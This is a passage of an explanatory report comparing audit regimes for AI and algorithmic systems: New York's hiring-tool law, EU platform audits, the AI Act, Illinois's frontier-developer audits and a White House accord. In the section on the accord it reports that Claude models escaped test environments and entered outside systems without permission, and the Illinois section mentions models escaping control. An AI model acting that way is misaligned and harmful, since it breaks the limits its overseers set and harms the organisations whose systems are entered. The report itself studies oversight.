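The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city interprets this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other factor, or overrule a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds. If the retailer's recruiters see a score of 74 beside an applicant's résumé and say they give the two equal weight, the law does not cover the tool. No outsider can check whether the recruiters really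 work that way.

We therefore can't calculate a compliance rate. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used tools the law covers, but 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer that posts nothing may have no tool that the law covers, may consider its tool exempt, or may be breaking the law.

The same discretion may explain why the published results look so good. An employer whose tool scores 0.60 in an audit can tell recruiters to rely less on the tool, decide that the law no longer applies and keep the audit private, while an employer whose tool scores 0.95 has no reason to do so. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general. *Applied and Filtered* reports that a later study of 116 of these audits called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

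Auditors found the law hard to apply. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective audit regime. The law's definitions of a covered tool and an independent auditor were unclear, so employers, vendors and auditors decided among themselves what the terms meant. Industry lobbying had also narrowed the range of tools covered. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites the interviews as evidence of wider problems with restricted access to data and disagreement over who is a legitimate auditor. If auditors disagree about what their job is, an employer can choose one whose interpretation it prefers.

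The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints, but candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, but the department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller also criticised the department's record-keeping and its reviews of bias audits, and the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

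The 17 cases are only possible violations, because the Comptroller's staff also had trouble telling which employers the law covers. Still, the department had missed nearly all of them, so an employer that ignored the law ran little risk of getting caught.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online services. The strictest apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these to have an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor and must have the audit done "at its own expense", as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) puts it.

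Much of the audit covers matters other than AI, such as how a platform handles reports of illegal content. The AI part deals mainly with recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees, and with the systems that target advertisements. This part is about to grow, because on August 31, 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules as a search engine. It also added Reddit and Roblox, which raised the total to 28 services (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal.

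Article 37 restricts the auditor's ties to the platform in three ways:

- **Other services.** The firm must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- **Tenure.** The same firm may not do these audits for one platform for more than ten years in a row.
- **Fees.** The fee may not depend on the audit's result.

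These limits go further than New York's, but the auditor can come under pressure from the platform. The firm can still sell the platform tax advice, and even on a fixed fee it may hope to be hired again. The platform itself must verify its auditor's independence, following steps the Commission has set (EU Reporter, *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*). *AI auditing* even classes Article 37 auditors as "internal", because they work under contract to the company they audit. That stretches the meaning of "internal", since these firms have other clients and the platform can't promote or dismiss their staff.

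Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). FTI Consulting carried out one of the other two, for X, formerly Twitter.

### What the auditors concluded

For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments (the platform complies but should improve something) or negative. The auditor can also decline to reach one. A single negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

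| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
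| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors were willing to fail their clients on some points, but often over paperwork. In the first round of audits, the main reasons for negative conclusions included missing controls, poor records and procedures that staff had not followed (KPMG, *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports*, 2025).

KPMG describes the change between rounds as a steady improvement, but it is one of the auditors and so has an interest in the scheme appearing to work. Its percentages for single obligations also exclude cases where auditors reached no conclusion, and the second round includes four services that had not been audited before. Results for individual services were also erratic. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round and had the highest share of them in the second. Wikipedia may have complied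 less, or its auditor may have become stricter.

Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive audit opinion of 2025. In April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had failed to protect minors (SCL, *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*, 2026). The Commission applied guidelines it had issued only in July 2025, so the auditor may have used a looser standard in good faith. Even so, the audit would not have alerted parents who relied on it to a possible problem.

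A third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026. Some were still missing on December 1, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), so it is too early to count the results.

### Auditing against the platform's own definitions

The DSA contains many vague terms. For example, platforms must act "without undue delay" and suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content. Someone has to decide what these terms mean before an auditor can test whether platforms comply with them.

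In the first round of DSA audits, the platforms mostly decided what the law's terms meant. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. EY's report copied out each rule and added Facebook's own definition where it had one. Facebook took "without undue delay" to mean 72 hours when handling users' complaints. Its threshold for "frequently" was seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user's content for 24 hours. Holznagel calls this surprisingly generous to offenders.

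The Commission's detailed rules for the audits may have encouraged this. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* says they base the audit criteria on the platform's own benchmarks, a change that many platforms and audit firms had requested. An auditor can still comment on a benchmark it finds weak. Holznagel argues that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law itself, not with a platform's reading of it. His argument is convincing, because otherwise a platform could pass by setting itself an easy target, as Facebook did when it rewrote a control that PwC had found inadequate.

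Auditors can do better under the same rules. FTI ran readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were clear, and said which ones it used.

### How auditors examined recommender systems

In its audit of YouTube, EY checked the recommender system's code and documentation and confirmed that the main factors used to choose videos matched those YouTube describes to its users. But EY wrote that it expressed no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. An auditor working this way could confirm that viewing history affects recommendations without finding out whether the system keeps showing diet videos to a teenager with an eating disorder.

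Very large platforms must also offer a feed that does not use profiling, which is what the platform has learned about the user. Facebook and Instagram offered this option, but campaign groups complained that the setting did not stay on. EY's audit didn't mention the problem. Holznagel thinks this was because EY had never worked out what a real choice between feeds would require.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors checked compliance with the rules on recommender systems and advertising at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They found that auditors tested the same obligations in different ways, often with little technical depth. Most of the methods, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and watching staff follow a procedure, came from financial auditing. These methods suit a payroll system, which should behave consistently,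 better than a recommender system, which responds differently to each user and keeps changing.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also simulate users. To check the ban on targeting minors with personalised advertisements, for instance, an auditor could create two accounts for 15-year-olds, use one to watch football and the other to watch make-up tutorials, and compare the advertisements they get. This can expose problems that don't appear in a company's documents. They cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for recommending a video, which found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have passed it despite these false ones.

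Small choices in how simulated users are set up, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result, and a platform could dispute any finding on those grounds. Auditors would need to publish their settings so that others could repeat the test.

In the first round, between 13% and 25% of platforms received a negative conclusion on their recommender systems, depending on the rule (KPMG). In the second, none did. The figures provide little information about what the systems recommend. Platforms do seem to have become better at disclosing the factors their systems use, though many still don't explain how much each factor counts.

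### Gaps where the Commission is investigating

Auditors often give no conclusion on the obligations that the Commission is already investigating. In its first-round audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the core duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or to elections. KPMG did the same for several of TikTok's obligations.

The European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms, recommends this approach in many cases because the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel answers that Article 37 contains no such exception and that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor could give a conclusion based on the available evidence and say that the Commission might know more.

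The gaps matter because the Commission tends to investigate the most serious risks. Systemic risk was the most common subject of its requests for information under the DSA, followed by recommender systems (KPMG). In 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Instagram's "addictive design", including its personalised recommendations, broke the rules. Instagram's auditor had given no overall opinion in either of the first two audit rounds.

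### What platforms did about negative conclusions

A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to write an implementation report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

Some platforms appear to have fixed problems. In the first round, auditors gave 22% of services a negative conclusion on the public advertisement library that the DSA requires, and another 56% got comments. A year later, KPMG found improvement at all but two of the services audited. Several platforms also stopped showing minors any advertisements. But the share of negative conclusions on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported rose from 15% to 43%, and KPMG found limited evidence that fixes in this area last. The audits also can't show why a platform changed, since the Commission was also pressuring the same companies.

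X refused to carry out some of the recommendations from its first-round auditor, FTI, and then replaced it. FTI was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on the management of systemic risk, even though the Commission was investigating X at the time. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and content moderation affected these risks. It also criticised X's handling of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, while FTI wanted X to consider whether leaving the posts up was itself a risk.

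X declined to follow these recommendations, saying that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation and no negative conclusions on anything else, although its overall opinion was still negative because of the investigations. BDO's report, published by X (2025), is 86 pages long, compared with 350 pages for FTI's, which was the longest of the first round.

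Albert asks whether this is already a case of "audit capture". X has not said that it was looking for a more lenient firm, and AliExpress also changed auditors that year. Some EU audit rules require companies to change firms regularly. But X could predict from the association's published guidance that BDO would probably stay silent on the questions where FTI had been most critical. Article 37 limits how long a platform may keep an auditor but does not stop it from dropping one early.

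Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor but rejected its advice. In 2026 Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir. FTI was therefore willing to repeat an unwelcome conclusion to a paying client. The Commission's guidelines on minors probably made that easier, because FTI no longer had to defend its own standard.

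### New York and the EU compared

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Employers that rely heavily on a hiring tool, as they judge for themselves | Services that the Commission names on a public list |
| Criteria | A fixed calculation with no passing mark | Broad legal duties, often defined by the platform |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The audit and the platform's response, with confidential parts removed |
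| After a bad result | No duty to change anything | Follow the recommendations or explain why not |
| Enforcement | City fines of up to $1,500 per violation, which can accumulate daily | Commission fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The clearest advantage of the EU's scheme is its public list of companies that must be audited. KPMG could report that Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit by December 2025 because both were on that list. When an employer in New York publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it was required to have one. The city could hardly list every employer that uses a hiring tool, but it could require employers to declare whether they use one and why they consider it exempt. That would at least let the city investigate false declarations.

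New York's advantage is that its audits require a calculation. Two competent auditors with the same data should get the same impact ratio, and a reader can compare one tool with another. But auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a platform has reduced its risks to elections, and so far most have avoided the question by checking whether the platform followed a procedure.

The Commission also has much more power to punish. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for the poor quality of its advertising library, and has fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe goods. But it bases its fines on its own investigations, and it has not said what weight, if any, it gives to FTI's findings about X.

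### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not require an outside auditor for most high-risk AI systems. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on subjects such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

The Act lists eight high-risk areas. In seven of them, including recruitment, education and law enforcement, providers assess their own systems. The eighth is biometrics, which includes some uses of face recognition. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise, an authorised outside body must assess them. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, goes through the existing approval process,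 which often involves an outside body.

The company that makes the résumé-scoring program would therefore review its own documents and procedures, sign a declaration that the program complies, and attach the CE mark found on toys and kettles. The Act does not require the employees who do this to be independent of the engineers, and nobody outside the company has to check their work unless an authority asks. However, the Act's requirements are much broader than New York's single calculation, and authorities can later demand the documents and impose fines.

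The EU has postponed the rules for the eight listed areas from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Until December 2027, the company can sell its program to an employer in Paris without an outside bias audit or a formal self-assessment, although European laws on discrimination and data protection already apply.

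## Audit duties of frontier developers

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that makes Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The state Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit requirement starts in January 2028. Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but no law makes them keep that promise.

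### Which companies Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of every "large frontier developer". A company falls into this group if it meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).
- It and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

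A start-up that trained an equally powerful model but earned only $100 million would not need an audit. The duty would apply 90 days after its revenue passed the threshold.

From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with Illinois's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. This may avoid one weakness of New York City's hiring law, under which outsiders can't tell which employers need an audit. If a developer wrongly considered itself exempt, someone would probably notice its absence from the list, because so few companies train models on this scale.

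### What the auditor checks

Each large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover harms such as unfairly rejecting job applicants, however many people are affected.

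The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous, the safeguards it will then apply, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the part of the act that deals with these frameworks, a reading DLA Piper (2026) shares. That part also requires the developer to publish a report on each new model by the time of its release and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other parts, so the audit does not cover them, although the law firm Cooley describes it as covering compliance with the whole act. An auditor could therefore report full compliance without checking whether the developer had punished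 an employee for warning the state.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor might argue that the model itself is one of the necessary materials, while a developer might reply that documents are enough to check compliance. The act doesn't name anyone to settle such a dispute.

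### What the report contains and who can read it

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures from the rules and recommend improvements where needed. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to make them work. The report must describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

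An Illinois developer must publish a summary and a copy of its audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send a copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. HireVue, by contrast, made readers ask for ORCAA's report.

However, the developer can first remove information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

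State officials get a redacted copy too. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped a promised test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have a good reason to redact details of how the test works, but if it also redacted the finding that it skipped the test, the attorney general might never learn of the violation. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. Investigators could therefore look for it later, but they would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

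Only the attorney general can sue under the act. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if they skip the audit, fail to publish the report, mislead the public about their compliance or break their own frameworks.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit could be no larger than the cost of the audit. Most developers would probably still prefer the audit to a public lawsuit. But the state act doesn't let the state stop a release or withdraw a model, however bad the auditor's report is.

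### The developer chooses and pays

Under the Illinois act, the developer picks its own auditor and may pay it. The act bars some obvious conflicts of interest. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm that owns its shares, or from promising a bonus for a clean report. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The developer can also replace an auditor that criticises it, as X did with FTI, so even an auditor paid a fixed fee may want to please the developer to get next year's contract.

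The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Bramwell's (2026) column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* argues that the act describes a profession that does not exist. That is a slight exaggeration, since METR and Apollo Research already do parts of the work. But there are no agreed standards for auditing a frontier developer comparable to those for auditing a company's accounts. Until someone writes them, each auditor will have to decide what "generally accepted" means, and a developer can choose an auditor whose interpretation it likes.

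Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Their firm, Skadden, advises companies on compliance. A trial could help a developer find and fix problems early. It would also show how strict a particular auditor is before the developer hires anyone for an audit it has to publish.

### How a weak framework can pass

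A developer can comply with its framework and still release a dangerous model, because the act requires it to set thresholds for danger but does not specify them.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add strong safeguards if at least 50% of novices can complete a mock weapons task with its model's help. In its trial, eight of the 20 novices who use the model succeed (40%), compared with one of the 20 who don't (5%). The model seems to have made success eight times as likely, but 40% is below the threshold, so the developer releases it without the safeguards.

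An auditor would find that the developer had set a threshold, run the test, recorded the result and followed its own rule. The auditor could truthfully report that the developer had complied.

Suppose a second developer sets its threshold at 10% and gets the same result. It adds the safeguards but skips a retest that it had also promised in its framework.

| | First developer | Second developer |
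|---|---|---|
| Threshold for adding safeguards | 50% of novices succeed | 10% of novices succeed |
| Result with the model's help | 40% | 40% |
| What the developer did | Released the model without safeguards | Added safeguards but skipped a promised retest |
| Likely audit conclusion | Complied | Departed from its framework |
| Possible penalty for a first violation | None | Up to $1 million |

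The second developer's model is probably safer, yet only that developer risks a fine. Lawyers might therefore advise developers to promise less, or to replace definite promises with vague ones that are hard to break.

A developer can also change its framework. If the first developer's threshold had originally been 30%, the developer could have raised it to 50% before the release, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Facebook did much the same when it rewrote a control that PwC had faulted.

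The act does limit this. Developers have to publish their frameworks, so outside experts can criticise a threshold of 50%, and the published justification for any change would draw attention to it. When assessing internal controls, the auditor might also be able to object that a control is too weak to work.

Developers must also describe how they build national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If those standards become strict, a weak framework will be harder to defend, but the companies under audit are the ones that form the industry consensus.

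Checking compliance is still useful, because even a strict framework protects nobody if the developer ignores it, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer is following it. An audit can show them, provided they don't take compliance to mean that the model is safe.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House has since listed Musk's company as SpaceX.

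The two-page accord sets out four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Controls.** The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they don't break into computer systems.
2. **Internal checks.** A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
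3. **Outside checks.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

This arrangement resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added. If the companies keep the second and fourth commitments, they could fill the gap in internal audit that Schuett found.

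The third commitment is in one way broader than the Illinois audit, because it covers whether the controls work. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor under the accord could, for example, try to get out of the test environment in the same way. A developer with a weak procedure would fail that test even if it had followed the procedure perfectly.

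But the accord creates no legal duties. It mentions that the commitments could become law later. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

### The December deadlines

The accord initially set no deadlines. On December 3, the six companies met officials from the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed on some. Stan reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Each also "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

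The companies are to hire auditors a month before the deadline for finishing the standards the auditors might use, so the auditors may begin without settled criteria. The companies will also write those standards themselves. A board committee that meets in late January is unlikely to have received much from an auditor hired in late December.

No date has been set for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies face no clear penalties for missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. Desai points out that the accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the audits, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise by hiring a team for a year, and another by paying for a two-week review of its documents.

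As of December 6, none of the six companies appears to have named its auditor for the accord. Some may cite people they already work with, such as Anthropic's embedded evaluators or OpenAI's four outside assessors. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so these arrangements might meet its requirement. But someone who tests a model's abilities has not necessarily checked whether the company's controls work.

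### Europe, California and New York

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks agree to test the models themselves, have independent outside evaluators test them too, and then report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

These evaluators would examine what the Illinois auditor can miss. In the example of the 50% threshold, an outside evaluator who repeated the trial would report that the model made novices eight times as likely to succeed, regardless of what the developer's framework allowed. But an evaluator who only tests the model might not notice that the company had ignored its own release rules. A developer would find it harder to hide a problem if it faced both checks than if it faced only one.

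The code's requirement to use outside evaluators has two main exceptions. The first covers a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process. The second covers a developer that has searched early enough and found nobody suitable. So few people do this work that a developer might search properly and still find nobody, but a half-hearted search could produce the same result.

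*AI Audits*, a memo that compares the EU code with several American state bills, proposes using the developer's report to the AI Office as the basis for audits elsewhere. This could save developers from preparing the same evidence several times, but a gap in the report might carry over to every audit based on it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require audits. Like the Illinois act, they make large developers publish a framework and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three follow the same template, but the details vary. For example, Levi and colleagues report that developers have 15 days to report an incident in California but 72 hours in Illinois and New York.

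In California and New York, the attorney general can punish a developer for breaking its promises but gets no yearly outside report showing whether the developer has kept them. The Illinois audits may partly fill this gap, because a developer will probably write one framework for all three states and anyone will be able to read the published part of the Illinois report. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. Privilege has already kept cyber insurers from learning the causes of some data breaches.

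### Proposals that are not yet law

Other American audit rules were still proposals in early December 2026. California's Assure Act, proposed that month, could bind developers only if the legislature passed it.

A discussion draft of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a part on transparency, "independent verification" and whistleblower protection for frontier AI. Legislators use discussion drafts to get comments before they settle on a bill, so the contents could easily change.

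A federal audit law could also replace the Illinois audit in practice. The Illinois act lets developers comply by following federal rules instead, if the state has recognised those rules as broadly equivalent or stricter. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent third-party audits. The White House accord seems unlikely to qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

### What developers, campaigners and auditors want

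Developers publicly support outside checks. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed at the White House the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, argues that outside assessment can bring valuable expertise "in appropriate contexts". That phrase leaves open who decides which contexts are appropriate. Under the accord, developers benefit both from customers' trust in the audits and from choosing the auditor and the scope. Faisal reports that the Forum will also handle communication between the companies and the task force. This role may give it influence over the standards that the auditors use.

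Safety organisations generally want more demanding audits. AVERI wants auditors to judge developers against outside standards as well as the developers' own claims, which would help when a developer's framework is weak. This change would also create more work for the kind of auditors that AVERI promotes, and one of AVERI's donors sells AI insurance.

Some safety researchers worry about their own independence. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten Redwood's existence. Redwood can therefore criticise developers more freely than an organisation that depends on early access to their models. But an official auditor needs a contract with the developer, so official audits may not be done by the people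 who have the least to lose from a harsh report.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of campaigners asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, which is separate from the accord. The coalition argued that Congress needs the framework to write good laws. Its members have a political interest in publication because they want such laws, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives, since outsiders can't judge a review without knowing its rules.

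Civil-liberties groups are more cautious about what audits can achieve. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT)'s *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice more kinds of risk. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. CDT works on a wide range of rights, including privacy and free expression, so it has reason to resist a narrow focus on catastrophes. Audits under the Illinois act will not cover discrimination, which gives CDT some grounds for concern.

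Firms that sell audits want clearer rules about who may do them. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent reviews of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. These measures would address gaps in the accord. They would also help Desai's company, Schellman, which is already accredited and could face fewer competitors if developers had to hire accredited firms. Desai also argues that audits must remain affordable for smaller developers, who would otherwise go without them, but stricter entry rules could raise prices by keeping new auditors out.

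## Rules meant to keep auditors independent

Most rules on auditors' independence block only one way a company can influence its auditor. A ban on owning the company's shares, for example, does nothing about an auditor who hopes for a job there. An auditor can therefore obey several of these rules and still have a good reason to please the client.

### Disclosure and financial ties

Disclosing an auditor's conflicts of interest lets readers allow for their influence but doesn't remove it. If an auditor reveals that 40% of its income comes from one developer, a careful reader will give less weight to a favourable report on that developer. But the reader can't tell how much less, because honest auditors and compromised ones would make the same disclosure.

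Readers of frontier evaluations sometimes lack basic facts, such as who carried them out. Brundage and colleagues favour public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their reports, citing research that found a signature requirement improved financial audits.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI and six other organisations founded in December 2025, has written a standard called AEF-1. Under AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and their pay may not depend on the results. They choose their own methods and aren't limited to checking the ones the company prefers. Readers should also learn who the evaluator is, what the evaluation covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication. The Forum can only recommend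 these terms, so a developer that dislikes them can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on them.

A ban on financial interests goes further than disclosure because it stops auditors from profiting when the company's shares rise. But many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that need auditing, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. That would let a specialist with $1 million in a developer's shares test whether its model helps with biological weapons. The lead auditor would be responsible for the conclusion but might not know enough biology to check it.

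These bans normally make an exception for the audit fee. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord would exceed even the 15% limit, because six equally large clients would each provide 16.7% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also have other kinds of clients. A higher limit would let auditors specialise, but they would depend more on each developer.

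### Other services, job moves and rotation

Some rules limit the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits, so that the company can't reward a lenient auditor with a consulting contract. These limits can also keep firms from auditing systems they helped to build. The EU's Digital Services Act sets such a limit for audits of large platforms. An auditor still has a reason to be lenient, though, because it wants the company to hire it again the next year.

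Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. A year's wait makes a job offer less tempting, though an auditor may still write a lenient report with that job in mind. Long waits also shrink the pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a frontier developer could do narrow technical tasks in audits as subcontractors.

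Rotation rules require a company to change auditors after a set period. An auditor in its last permitted year can't lose a renewal by being critical, and the next auditor may notice problems the previous one had come to accept. But a new auditor may miss faults while it learns how the company works. Rotation may also do less for independence if only three firms can do the work, because each may expect to get the client back later.

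Rotation rules don't necessarily protect an auditor from being replaced early, as happened to FTI at X. A three-year term that the company could not cut short would remove that threat until renewal. No AI audit law in New York City, Illinois or the EU guarantees an auditor such a term.

### California's registry of AI auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

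CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This seems to include checking whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that California makes it publish. Someone who only tests what a model can do would probably not have to register.

Auditors must tell the agency which California laws they audit against, what certifications they hold, and which standards and procedures they use. They don't have to pass an exam. The registry must include a statement that California does not endorse anyone on it, but some customers will probably treat a registration number as a sign of quality.

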